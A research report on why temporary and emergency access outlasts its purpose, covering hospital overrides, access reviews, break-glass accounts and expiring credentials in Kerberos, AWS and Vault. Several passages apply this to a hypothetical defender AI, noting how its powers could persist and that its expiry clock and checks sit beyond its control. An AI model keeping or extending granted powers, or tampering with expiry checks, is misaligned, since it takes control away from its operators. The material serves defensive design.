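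A defender AI would work through service accounts and keys, so this evidence is closer to its situation than audits of departed staff are. The two situations differ most when access is granted. People created most of the leaked keys for ongoing work and may never have planned to revoke them, whereas an operator who widens a defender's powers during an attack knows the need is temporary and can record every key from the start. But a defender could create new keys and rules far faster than a person. If it made 1,000 during one attack each month and the operator promptly removed 99 percent, 10 would remain each time. If those each lasted two years, about 240 would be live at once.

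## What happens to emergency access after the emergency?

Emergency access can outlast an emergency in two ways. The permission may stay live, so that an engineer who received administrator rights during an outage still has them a month later. Or each permission may end on time while people keep using the emergency route for everyday work, because their normal access doesn't cover their job. An auditor could find leftover rights in a list of live permissions, but would have to count how often people use the emergency route, and for what, to detect everyday use.

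### Time limits on emergency accounts

NIST lets organizations choose how soon emergency accounts end automatically, but some US government rules set a specific limit. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, uses a shorter limit where a breach would do more damage. Cloudaware's *AC-2(2) Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management (M)(H)* gives a limit of 96 hours from last use for FedRAMP's moderate baseline, and The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5.1 HIGH AC-2(2)* gives 24 hours for the high baseline.

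US military configuration guides, which specify secure settings for each operating system, mostly set a 72-hour limit on temporary or emergency accounts. Tenable's *CCI-000016* lists dozens of these rules. Most name only temporary accounts, but the rules for macOS 10.15 and later also name emergency accounts, and one rule for Ubuntu Linux 24.04 names only emergency accounts.

The starting point of a time limit matters as much as its length. If an account created on Monday has a 72-hour limit that runs from creation, it expires on Thursday. A 96-hour limit that runs from last use restarts with each login, which is also the weakness of the idle-account rules at USCIS and ICE. Several of the Linux rules avoid this problem by requiring administrators to set an expiry time when they create the account.

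Very little has been published on whether organizations meet these limits. Few studies, if any, measure how long emergency grants last after people have finished using them. A researcher would need to know both when the permission stopped working and when the holder stopped needing it. Systems usually log when a permission ends, but when the need ended is a judgment that people under pressure seldom write down.

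### Urgent access at the US Treasury

One detailed public account of urgent access that ended concerns the US Treasury. In January 2025 a presidential order set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and told agencies to give it prompt access to their unclassified systems. Officials had to arrange powerful access within days, though this was not break-glass access because nothing had broken down. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) examines two members of the Treasury's DOGE team who worked with the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which processes payments for most federal agencies.

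One of them, "employee B", received direct access to view, copy and print data in three payment systems. On January 31 an administrator mistakenly added permission to change data in one of the systems, the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to submit payments. The request had switched between read-only and read/write access several times, and it specified read/write when officials approved it. The bureau corrected the mistake within a day. Officials say the employee could not have used the extra permission because they did not log in until February 5. GAO found no changes to the data. The employee resigned on February 6, and the bureau removed the access the same day, although its policy allowed two business days.

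The bureau handled other steps less well. The employee had not completed security training or signed the bureau's security rules. Officials assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already signed them. Nobody held an exit interview or got the employee to acknowledge the duty to protect data after leaving. The bureau also had no process for checking that the access it granted matched what officials had approved, so it could not reliably catch similar mistakes.

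Removing an account doesn't recover data the user has already sent elsewhere. On January 30 the employee had emailed payment information on more than 350 people to two DOGE staff at another agency, without encrypting it or getting approval. The bureau discovered this only when it examined the employee's laptop after the resignation.

The other team member, "employee A", had no account on the payment systems. Bureau staff instead opened systems on request and let employee A look "over the shoulder". The logs do not link those views to employee A, so the bureau cannot list which systems the employee saw. There was no account to remove, and an auditor cannot use the logs to establish when this access ended.

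The case shows that an agency can end powerful access within a day when it is dealing with one named person, a few accounts and a resignation that everyone notices. But the removal happened under intense scrutiny, and two days later a court order barred the DOGE team from Treasury's payment systems. We can't infer how quickly the bureau removes access in an ordinary week. Because the removal followed a resignation, we also don't know whether the access would have ended when the employee's work on the payment systems did.

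### Emergency accounts that never expire

Some emergency accounts are supposed to be permanent. Microsoft advises organizations that use Entra ID to keep at least two emergency accounts with the Global Administrator role, which has very broad powers, and to make that role permanently active. The accounts' credentials must not expire, and automatic cleanup of unused accounts must not remove them. A post on Microsoft Tech Community advises against time-restricted activation for such accounts.

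This advice doesn't contradict the federal time limits, because Microsoft is describing what NIST calls accounts of last resort, which are exempt. But an organization that mistakenly applied the 96-hour rule to these accounts would disable them four days after each test login.

Keeping permanent emergency access can be rational because temporary access depends on other things working. Suppose a company makes all its administrators eligible for their roles but not active in them, requires approval for each activation and names no approvers. Entra ID then makes the active administrators the approvers by default. Since there are none, nobody can approve a request, and the company has locked itself out. Microsoft also warns that a phone outage can stop administrators from confirming a login, and that the outside service an organization uses to check identities can fail.

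A permanent emergency account is a constant target for theft because it is so powerful. TechTarget compares it to a master key that will tempt attackers. Microsoft advises organizations to exempt the account from policies that could block a login, such as a rule that admits only approved devices. A thief with the credential would therefore face fewer checks. If several administrators share the account, its logs may not show which of them used it, so Microsoft presents individual emergency accounts as a more accountable alternative.

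A company can compare the two risks directly. Let q be the yearly chance of a lockout that only the spare account could end, and L the loss the account would prevent. Let p be the yearly chance that someone misuses the account, and D the damage that would follow. Keeping the account is worthwhile if:

qL > pD

If the company expects one such lockout every 20 years, at a cost of $2 million, the account is worth $100,000 a year. If misuse would cost $20 million, the company should keep the account only if the yearly chance of misuse is below 0.5 percent.

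Most of Microsoft's safeguards reduce the chance of misuse or the damage from it. Administrators can keep physical security keys in fireproof safes in separate places, set an alert for every login, and review each use to see whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. They should test the accounts at least every 90 days and change the safe's combination when someone who knows it leaves.

After an emergency, someone who used a physical key can return it to the safe, but someone who used a password may still remember it. The Tech Community post recommends a long password that administrators change twice a year. If they changed it only on that schedule, someone who learned it during an emergency could use it for up to six months.

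### When the exception becomes routine

Hospitals let staff override the normal limits on access to patient records, because blocking a doctor from an unconscious patient's record could do serious harm. Hospital record systems log who opened which record and often why, so they provide some of the best evidence on exceptions that become routine.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. They found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. They also judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative.

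*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, reports Røstad's results for eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff there could override the access rules through an emergency route or a general route, which was for lawful, ordinary work that the rules' writers had not anticipated. To use the general route, staff chose or wrote a reason. Over one month, the general route accounted for 17 percent of record views and the emergency route for less than 0.1 percent.

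*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study with a much higher figure, in which staff had used self-authorization to open about half of 100,000 patient records. The two figures are compatible because the higher one is a share of records and the lower one is a share of views. If staff open a record ten times and override the limits once, the whole record counts towards the higher figure. The study also found that about 45 percent of users had authorized themselves.

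Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that overrides are needed because care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules. Most of the missing reasons she identified, which Hystad lists, were for routine work. Staff needed records to handle referrals, answer patients' questions and send information to insurers. Sometimes a patient was in the ward but the administrative system had not registered her there, so the record system denied access to the staff treating her.

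Later data show a similar pattern. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, overrides accounted for about 15 percent of opened documents, and a third of the most frequent users did not consciously choose a reason. Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway changed its system in October 2012 to link access more closely to decisions about each patient's treatment. Hystad obtained its override log for August and September 2013:

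| Reason selected | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Inquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Document requests from public or legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Inquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| Seven other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |

The log doesn't include ordinary views, so we can't compare these figures with the 17 percent in central Norway. Much of the use was clearly paperwork. The hospital's 588 secretaries made more than a third of the overrides, about 20 each, while its 452 senior doctors averaged fewer than 8. The recorded reasons are less reliable, because staff told Hystad that users could choose the wrong reason and that the right one was often missing from the list.

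Each override at Sørlandet lasted one day by default, though users could extend it themselves. An auditor who checked only whether these grants had ended might find nothing wrong, even though staff could reopen the same record the next day by giving another reason. Staff complained that overrides were cumbersome, and the hospital responded partly by giving them broader standing access than it had originally wanted.

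Frequent overrides are also hard to review. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of Sørlandet's nearly 17,000 monthly overrides, the work would take about 560 hours a month, or more than three full-time jobs. Software can narrow the search. A pilot at Oslo University Hospital analyzed about 7.3 million record views, flagged 150 as especially unusual and sent 29 to managers. In two Norwegian surveys, however, 14 and 18 percent of health staff admitted reading records without a professional reason. The surveys did not cover the same people and period as the pilot, but the gap suggests that the software missed a good deal of improper access.

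A separate emergency route makes real emergencies easier to check. Norway's security code for health care requires hospitals to follow up every emergency override, and Sørlandet had only about three a day. If staff had used the same route for inquiries and insurance requests, those three would have been hard to find among some 550 overrides a day.

### Australia's emergency button

In Australia's national system, My Health Record, some staff used the emergency function for non-emergency purposes. Patients can restrict who sees their records, and the function overrides those restrictions. According to the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, this access lasts at most five days. OAIC's *MHR emergency access function FAQs* explains that the grant goes to the whole organization, so it may cover many people who had no part in the emergency.

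PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*, a news account of a 2019 audit, reports that monthly use of emergency access rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that only 8.2 percent of uses were as intended. The rise is hard to interpret because the system expanded in that period to cover about nine in ten Australians. The 8.2 percent is the share of uses on records that had restrictions to override, so in most of the other cases staff probably saw nothing they could not have seen anyway. The national audit office, ANAO, still concluded that the agency could not be sure that every emergency use respected patients' privacy.

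Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), later surveyed 150 clinics and 150 pharmacies for its *My Health Record Emergency Access Summary Assessment Report* (2024). All had used the emergency access function in 2022, according to the agency's logs, but 65 percent of those that responded said they had not. Fewer than 13 percent reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 with a policy of recording emergency access, almost half did not keep the records.

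OAIC also found that over 63 percent of respondents gave no reason that matched the legal test for an emergency. About half of these said their organization didn't use the function, so the figure reflects ignorance as well as non-emergency use. The most common other reason was that the patient had consented, which can make access lawful but doesn't meet the emergency test. Just 5 percent gave only unauthorized reasons. Misuse may therefore be fairly limited, but most of these organizations had no way to tell whether it was.

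If a defender AI's everyday permissions don't cover its work, its operator will have to approve emergency powers repeatedly and may eventually make them permanent, much as Sørlandet hospital widened its staff's normal access. The comparison is limited because hospital staff mostly used overrides to read records, which creates no new accounts or rules, while a defender would use emergency powers to change the systems it protects.

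## Why is temporary access left in place?

Sørlandet hospital chose to widen its staff's access, but access can also remain without anyone deciding to keep it. This may happen because nobody reports that its purpose has ended, or because nobody is responsible for it. Administrators may not know what depends on the access, or may worry that removing it will interrupt someone's work. Later reviewers may be unable to tell which permissions people still need. Most research on these causes covers ordinary staff access rather than temporary grants, so it describes failures to remove access in general, including access that nobody had planned to end.

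### Nobody reports the end or owns the grant

For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who manage access at two universities and three nonprofit organizations. Most of them handled door locks and swipe cards rather than computer files. The researchers found that the people who decide who should have access are usually not the people who change the settings. A manager may know that a project has finished but be unable to see the list of permissions, while the administrator who can see it doesn't know about the project.

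Six of the 13 said nobody had told them about some staff changes that should have altered someone's access. One network administrator, whom the researchers call Ralf, disabled accounts as soon as he learned that their holders had left. Colleagues then complained because someone else they had brought in was using the old account. Another administrator sent managers a monthly list of who had access to what, but two people who regularly received such lists read them only once or twice a year.

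Even an administrator who suspects that access is out of date may not know whom to ask. A file-system administrator at one university let only a folder's listed owner decide who could use it. The listed owner had often left, so the administrator emailed a trusted assistant to ask who had taken over. A temporary grant can easily have no clear owner. The manager of the engineer who repaired the payment server may have approved her access, but the payments team runs the server and the security team runs the access tool. Any of them could ask for the grant to end, but each could assume that another will.

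Bauer and colleagues interviewed no one at a for-profit company, but Sinclair (2013), in *Access Control In and For the Real World*, studied 52 people at four companies in finance, software and health care and judged current practice "dysfunctional at best". The problem therefore extends beyond universities and nonprofits, though neither study measured how much access remained after it was no longer needed.

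### Nobody knows what depends on it

To remove a permission safely, an administrator needs to know who or what still uses it. Ralf's memory was his organization's most complete record of how the systems fitted together, and his manager wanted him to write it down in case he had an accident. In one university department, staff noted each key on an index card under the holder's name but didn't update the card when someone changed the lock, so it could list access the person no longer had.

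Government agencies give similar explanations. FedScoop reports that CBP, the US border agency, blamed its failures partly on human error and on being unable to accurately track changes in account access over time. Its parent department, DHS, had an internal database for tracking revoked security clearances but wasn't using it, according to The Intercept.

Poor records can also lead an administrator to think she has removed access when she has not. A dissertation by Groll (2025) describes how an employee can receive the same permission through two roles, such as customer support and system administrator. If only one role is removed, the employee keeps the permission. According to Jamison, auditors at CBP found more than 100 unauthorized paths that could give users administrator-level permissions.

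When an administrator removes access that people still need, those people get an "access denied" message and ask for help. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) found in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* that administrators introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1 percent of such cases, often through trial and error. A mistaken removal can therefore leave someone with more access than before. If an administrator loosens three settings and only the last one solves the problem, the other two may stay loosened because nobody else knows about them.

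### Why access reviews miss excess permissions

In an access review, managers or system owners periodically go through a list of permissions and decide which to keep. Many organizations run these reviews because financial or health-care regulations require them. In principle, a review should catch unneeded access no matter why it was left in place.

Groll and three colleagues examined a quarterly review of permissions at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make. They kept 93.9 percent of the permissions and removed 1.2 percent. They made no decision on the other 4.8 percent, for reasons such as illness and technical problems.

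A low removal rate doesn't prove that reviewers made mistakes, because most of the permissions may have been correct. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organizations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8 percent. If that were true of Groll's company, about 16,300 of its permissions would have been excessive and the reviewers would have removed at most one in 18 of them. But the 22.8 percent is an estimate, and the company's share may have been lower because it reviewed permissions every quarter.

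Groll's team also found specific mistakes. They built software that predicted how other reviewers would have decided each case, and flagged permissions that a reviewer had kept but the others would probably have removed. Among 36,181 decisions about one large application, it flagged 33, and experts at the company and its software supplier helped confirm that 30 were wrong. The researchers had set the software to flag only a few cases, so 30 is a minimum. In one example, a manager marked permissions held by two employees for removal because the employees had left the month before. A system administrator who had not heard they had left kept four of their other permissions.

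The workload alone doesn't explain such mistakes. Groll's reviewers had an average of 84 decisions each. In an experiment by Baumer and colleagues, participants took an average of 22 minutes to make 160 decisions. At that speed, 84 decisions would take about 12 minutes. Some of Groll's reviewers may have had far longer lists, and real permissions often have unclear names. But a reviewer who doesn't know that someone has left will get the answer wrong even with plenty of time.

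Better software seems to improve reviewers' speed more than their accuracy. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed practitioners, who described difficulties with the number of permissions, their technical complexity, frequent reviews, human error and exceptional cases. The background research in Jaferian (2014), *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, included a field study of 19 security practitioners and a survey of 49. The three researchers then designed a new review screen and compared it with two commercial systems in a test with 340 people. The new screen made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

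Baumer and colleagues tested how people review permissions when they have all the facts. They gave 102 participants, mostly students of business computing and security, a one-page guide to the teams' work in a fictional marketing department and asked them to review its 160 permissions. Exactly half of the permissions were excessive, and nobody faced consequences for a mistake, but participants still kept 56 percent. On average, they kept about 19 of the 80 excessive permissions and removed about 9 of the 80 that staff needed. The researchers suggest that people generally prefer to leave things as they are, although their data can't confirm it.

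That preference looks too weak to explain a removal rate of 1.2 percent if close to a fifth of the company's permissions were excessive. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Kern (2026), in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, found no earlier research on whether review decisions are correct. Kern co-wrote both Groll's study of the company and Baumer's experiment, and several of the researchers worked for Nexis, which sells access review software.

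### Who pays for a mistake

Administrators may also have a reason to keep access that the organization would be better off removing. Suppose that removing a grant has a 5 percent chance of causing a $10,000 interruption, and that keeping it has a 0.1 percent chance of leading to a $1 million breach. These figures are invented, but they show how the incentive works:

Average cost of removing = 0.05 × $10,000 = $500

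Average cost of keeping = 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

The organization expects to save $500 on balance by removing the grant. The administrator, however, cares about the costs for which her managers blame her. Let *a* be the share of an interruption's cost that she bears as blame, and *b* the share of a breach's cost. She does better by removing the grant only if:

*b* × $1,000 > *a* × $500

She will remove the grant only if her share of the blame for a breach is more than half her share for an interruption. If her managers blame her fully for interruptions and never for breaches, removing the grant costs her $500 on average and keeping it costs her nothing, so she will keep it even if she knows the organization's figures.

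Baumer and colleagues give two reasons why the blame is likely to be uneven. People notice a mistaken removal quickly and can see who made it, while a mistaken approval may stay hidden. Responsibility for a mistaken approval is also shared with everyone who approved the same permission earlier. Suppose everyone who has approved a grant shares the blame for a breach equally, while one person takes all the blame for an interruption. If the first reviewer would bear $1,000 for keeping the grant and $500 for removing it, they would remove it. A second reviewer would bear $500 either way and have no preference, and a third would bear only $333 for keeping it and would keep it. Under these assumptions, once a grant gets past two reviews, each later reviewer takes less risk by approving it.

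Bauer and colleagues found that administrators worried about blame, including for giving access to the wrong person. Most kept a record of who had asked for each change, usually the emailed request, in case of trouble. That record protects an administrator who leaves access in place, because it shows that somebody asked for it, but she has no such protection if she removes the access on her own initiative.

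### Blame or missing information?

A simpler explanation is that administrators don't know about unneeded access or don't have time to remove it. Accounts of people who have left allow a rough test. Closing one rarely interrupts anyone's work, so an administrator who worries only about interruptions would have little reason to leave it open. Yet federal auditors found many such accounts still live, and most of the delays at USCIS, the immigration agency, followed late, incorrect or missing notice of departures. Missing information explains this better than fear of blame does. Ralf's behavior also fits, since he disabled accounts once he knew about a departure, even though colleagues complained.

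The inspector general's summary of three DHS audits, which HSToday reproduces, attributes the access failures to weak internal controls and oversight. The agencies also failed to install all required security settings and updates, but the summary attributes that to their worry about harming operations. The auditors therefore recognized fear of interruptions as a cause but didn't apply it to access. This is only modest evidence against the blame model, because officials may find it easier to admit to weak controls than to protecting themselves.

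The model is more plausible for access that somebody may still be using, such as the old permissions of employees who change jobs. CBP refused to remove these permissions automatically after the transfer date, which favors uninterrupted work over prompt removal. But this doesn't show that anyone feared blame, because CBP may have thought that interruptions would do more harm than leftover access.

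Groll's example of the two employees who had left doesn't settle the matter either. The manager knew they had left and the administrator didn't, which is probably enough to explain why the manager and the administrator made different decisions. But those two also had different jobs, and the administrator may have expected more blame if a system stopped working.

An experiment could test whether administrators leave access in place mainly because they lack information or because they fear blame. A company could select grants whose purpose has ended and randomly divide the administrators responsible for them into four groups. One group would receive proof that the access is no longer needed, such as a closed ticket and a log showing no recent use. Another would receive a promise that managers won't blame them if removing the access interrupts work. The third would receive both, and the fourth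 neither. If missing information is the main cause, the proof should greatly increase removals and the promise should add little. The promise should increase removals even without the proof if fear of blame is the main cause.

The company would need all four groups because proof also reduces the risk of blame. For an administrator who bears the full cost of a $10,000 interruption, a log that lowers the chance of one from 5 to 0.5 percent cuts the expected loss from removing the grant from $500 to $50. More removals after such a notice could therefore support either explanation. None of the studies above varied information and blame separately.

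### What expiry changes

Expiry removes some of these causes and moves others to the moment when somebody asks for a renewal.

| Cause | Effect of expiry |
|---|---|
| Nobody reports that the purpose has ended | Removed, because access ends without a report |
| Nobody is responsible for the grant | Removed for ending it, but renewal still needs an approver |
| Nobody knows what depends on it | Moved: people may find out only when the grant lapses |
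| Removal might interrupt work | Moved: refusing a renewal carries the same risk |
| Reviewers can't judge long lists | Reduced: approvers see only the requests, but may know no more about each one |

One of the administrators in Bauer and colleagues' study used expiry for temporary staff. He entered a start and end date for each person, and the system removed their access on time. He said this worked well, but managers occasionally forgot to tell him about a change of plan and someone lost access too early. Managers still failed to report some changes, but with expiry, a missed report cut off someone who still needed access and would notice, instead of leaving access open to someone who no longer needed it.

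Expiry also provides information about who still needs access, because holders have to ask to keep it. Suppose 1,000 grants reach their end date and people still need 200 of them. If 95 percent of the holders who need access ask for a renewal, and 10 percent of the others also ask, approvers will receive 270 requests. The other 730 grants will lapse, interrupting necessary work in only 10 cases. Even if approvers agree to every request, 80 unneeded grants will remain, compared with 800 if nobody had removed any. But if every holder asks out of habit, or software renews the grants automatically, all 800 will remain.

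An approver who refuses a renewal faces the same uneven blame as an administrator who removes a grant. Requiring a written reason may not help much. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues that his organization had required a note for each permission under review, and that one user typed question marks in every box.

Changing the default does not make people better at judging which permissions are necessary. In Baumer and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw "remove" already selected for every permission removed 77 on average, compared with about 68 among those who saw nothing selected. But they also removed more permissions that staff needed, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

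Some of these causes would matter less for a defender AI if its operator recorded every grant from the start. But removing the AI's powers too early could cost far more than an ordinary interruption, because an intruder still in the network could resume the attack. If a mistaken removal would cost $1 million instead of $10,000, a 5 percent chance of a mistake gives removal an average cost of $50,000. If keeping the powers still cost $1,000 on average, the operator would be right to keep them for now, even if nobody feared blame. Removal would be worthwhile only once the chance that the attack was continuing fell below 0.1 percent, and few operators could be that sure.

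## How does a self-expiring grant work?

Computer scientists worked out the logic of self-expiring grants to solve a problem that had little to do with security. In the 1980s, workstations often cached files from a central server, keeping local copies because these were quicker to read. When somebody changed a file on the server, the copies went out of date.

A workstation could avoid this by checking with the server before every read that its copy was still current, but that was slow. The server could instead notify the workstation of any change, which was fast but failed when a workstation crashed or lost its connection. The server then had to either block the change until the workstation came back, possibly forever, or allow it and leave the workstation with an outdated copy.

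In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) describe a lease as a fixed-term guarantee that nobody will change a file without the holder's approval. In their example, a workstation takes a 10-second lease on a document-formatting program. Five seconds later, it can run its own copy again without checking with the server, but after ten seconds it has to check. Before accepting a new version, the server needs every leaseholder's approval. If one doesn't respond, the server waits only until that lease expires.

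The holder has to stop slightly early to be safe, so the term it can use is shorter than the term the server grants:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term at the server and t_c is the term the workstation can use. The message carrying the lease takes m_prop to travel and m_proc to process at each end, and ε allows for differences between the two clocks. Suppose the server grants 10 seconds, the message takes 50 milliseconds to travel and 1 millisecond to process at each end, and the clocks may differ by 100 milliseconds. The workstation can use the lease for 10 − 0.052 − 0.1 = 9.848 seconds. If the server granted only 100 milliseconds, the usable term would be zero. Gray and Cheriton point out that such a lease is worse than none, because it delays people who want to change the file and helps nobody read it.

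Longer terms mean fewer messages. If a workstation reads files R times a second, one request covers the read that prompted it and about R × t_c more. The workstation therefore sends only 1/(1 + R × t_c) of the checking messages it would send without leases. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second while a workstation recompiled the file server's software. At that rate, ignoring the small corrections for delay and clock error, the formula gives these results:

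| Lease term | Checking messages, compared with no lease | Longest wait for a crashed holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 54% | 1 second |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 10 seconds |
| 1 minute | 2% | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 0.03% | 1 hour |

A lease term of about 10 seconds achieves most of the possible reduction in server traffic, while longer terms keep increasing the wait after a crash. Gray and Cheriton therefore favored that term, at which the server's total traffic was only 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never end.

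### From files to permissions

Permissions can expire in the same way, with a similar trade-off. Shorter grants need more renewals, which take up people's time, but longer grants leave access live after it is needed. Suppose repairs take about four hours on average but vary widely. A company that grants rights for 30 minutes at a time will handle eight or nine requests per repair, and the rights will outlast the work by about 15 minutes on average. With four-hour grants, it will usually handle one or two requests, but the rights will outlast the work by about two hours on average.

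However, Gray and Cheriton relied on the holder to stop using the lease when it expired. The workstation reads its own copy, so the server has no way to detect continued use. If the workstation's clock runs slow, it may keep using the lease after it has expired on the server. Their guarantee also excludes certain "Byzantine" failures, in which part of a system behaves arbitrarily, including dishonestly. Such failures include an engineer deciding to keep her rights or an intruder using her stolen login. A permission can end reliably only if the system it gives access to refuses the holder once it expires.

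### An end time sealed into the credential

Kerberos, a login system for computer networks, puts the end time inside the credential. The engineer proves her identity to a central ticket server, which gives her a ticket for the payment server. The ticket contains her name, a temporary key and an end time, all encrypted with a key that only the two servers know. She can't change the end time without the payment server detecting it. When she presents the ticket, the payment server decrypts it and compares the end time with its own clock. It doesn't need to contact the ticket server, and nobody has to take the ticket back.

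Under the rules in *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005), a server allows for inaccurate clocks by rejecting a ticket as expired only when its end time has passed by more than a permitted difference, typically about five minutes. A ticket that ends at 5:00 therefore works until 5:05 by the payment server's clock, which is 5:10 in actual time if that clock is five minutes slow. This allowance lengthens the holder's term, whereas Gray and Cheriton's shortens it. Five extra minutes hardly matter for an engineer with a four-hour grant, but a defender AI that took ten actions a second could take 3,000 in that time.

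A Kerberos ticket proves only who the holder is. The payment server decides separately what she may do, so when the ticket expires, that doesn't remove her from the server's list of administrators. If she is still on the list, she can log in again and get a new ticket. Whether her open connection closes when the ticket expires depends on the application.

A renewable ticket has two end times. It might expire after an hour unless renewed, and be renewable for up to a day. The ticket server can check a list of stolen tickets at each renewal, so a thief would lose access within about an hour of the theft being reported instead of within a day.

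AWS, Amazon's cloud service, issues temporary credentials that last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Each request made with them has to include a session token, which AWS checks. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* explains that AWS stops recognizing the credentials after they expire, so nobody needs to revoke them. Holders can't extend them but can request new ones if they still have permission.

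Ending access early is harder. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke credentials once AWS has issued them, but AWS checks what they allow at every request. An administrator can therefore remove all of a credential's permissions while it remains valid. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes one method, which is to refuse all credentials issued for a role before a chosen time. This also cuts off everyone else using the role until they request new credentials. An intruder who can still request the role could also get new credentials, so the administrator has to block those requests too.

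This method doesn't work on temporary credentials created by the root user, the most powerful login on an AWS account, because administrators can't change those credentials' permissions. AWS recommends not creating such credentials.

### An account that a manager must delete

A database that accepts only ordinary usernames and passwords can't read an end time sealed into a ticket. Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing and issuing passwords and keys, instead creates an account and deletes it later. HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets for database credential management* describes the steps for a PostgreSQL database.

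An operator gives Vault an administrator login to the database and sets new accounts to last one hour by default and 24 hours at most. When a program asks for access, Vault logs in to the database and creates an account with a new password and permission to read the tables. It passes the username and password to the program and records a lease, which the program can renew up to the 24-hour maximum. When the lease runs out, Vault logs in again and deletes the account.

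Vault also tracks some derived grants. According to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, when someone revokes a login token, Vault revokes every lease the token created. Griffiths and Wade's database similarly withdrew permissions that users had passed on. But if one of these accounts had broader rights and its holder used it to create another account inside the database, Vault would have no lease for the new account and wouldn't delete it.

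Long terms have another drawback, because Vault has to keep a record of every live lease. HashiCorp's *Revoking Vault leases in bulk* gives a default limit of 300,000 leases for new Vault Enterprise installations. By Little's law, a company whose programs request ten accounts a second would have 36,000 live leases with a one-hour term. With a 24-hour term it would have 864,000, nearly three times the limit, even if each program needed its account for only a few seconds.

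### When Vault cannot delete an account

If Vault can't reach the database when a lease ends, it retries after increasingly long delays, according to HashiCorp's *Expiration Manager*. Since version 1.8, Vault has stopped trying after six failed attempts and marked the lease "irrevocable", as HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot irrevocable leases* explains.

The risk depends on whether the database itself is down or only Vault's connection to it. If the database is down, nobody can use the account, but it may still be there when the database comes back, and by then Vault may have stopped trying to delete it. If only the connection has failed, the program can keep using the account throughout. HashiCorp's *How to list and revoke Vault irrevocable leases by Vault lease id* includes an example of a lease stuck because Vault had no network route to the database.

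Operators can clear these leases from Vault's records without deleting the accounts. In its troubleshooting tutorial, HashiCorp switches off a test database and lets a lease expire. An ordinary command to revoke the lease fails. A forced command succeeds, and the number of irrevocable leases falls from one to zero, although the database is still off. HashiCorp's */sys/leases* warns that with forced revocation Vault "abdicates responsibility" for ensuring that the credentials stop working. Operators can also set Vault to delete irrevocable leases automatically after two days or more. An auditor who then counted leases would find nothing wrong, so the grant would pass the record test but could still fail the use test.

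Vault's PostgreSQL example includes a partial safeguard. When Vault creates the account, it writes an end date into the database, and PostgreSQL stops accepting the password after that date even if Vault never deletes the account. However, the date applies only to the password, so someone who can log in to the account without a password can still do so after it passes.

Vault can also fail to remove the account even when it reaches the database. Organizations can write their own deletion commands, and IBM warns that these may not be enough to remove the credentials. It advises testing the command by letting a lease expire or revoking one, then checking the database.

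*Vault Renewed Nearly-Expired Leases With Incorrect Non-Expiring TTLs* (2021) describes a related bug that HashiCorp fixed that year. If a program renewed a lease in the last second of its maximum term, Vault rounded the remaining time down to zero and then treated zero as "never expires". HashiCorp believes automated renewals on tight schedules were the most likely to trigger it. The bug affected both Vault's own login tokens and the accounts it had created in other systems, such as databases. The tokens posed no risk because Vault checks them itself and refused them, but it had not deleted the accounts, so those systems might still accept them.

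### Comparing the two designs

A sealed end time and a scheduled deletion fail in different circumstances:

| What goes wrong | End time sealed into the credential | Account that a manager must delete |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer or manager is down at the end time | Access ends on time | The account stays until the manager recovers |
| The network between the manager and the resource is down | Access ends on time | The account stays, and Vault stops trying after six failures |
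| The resource's clock is slow | Access ends late | No effect, unless the resource also checks an end date |
| The manager's clock loses time during the term | No effect on credentials already issued | Deletion is late |
| Someone needs to end access early | The resource needs another check, such as AWS's check of permissions | The manager can delete the account if it can reach the resource |

A sealed end time is the safer choice when the main worry is access that lasts too long, because the access ends without any further contact with the central system. But it can cut off someone who still needs access. If the ticket server is down at 5 a.m. and the engineer is still working, she can't renew her ticket. An attacker who disrupts the central system could stop a defender from renewing its powers if end times are sealed, or keep a stolen account alive if the system relies on scheduled deletion.

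Neither design can restrain a holder who fully controls the resource. An administrator of the payment server could set its clock back or switch off the check for expired tickets. An operator who wants a defender's powers to end on time therefore has to keep the clock and the check outside the defender's control.

### Just-in-time access

Just-in-time access, such as Microsoft's eligible administrator roles, puts time limits on people's most powerful rights. In *Killing Standing Privileges* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, recommends 30 to 60 minutes for routine changes, a few hours for planned maintenance, and longer only with a documented reason.

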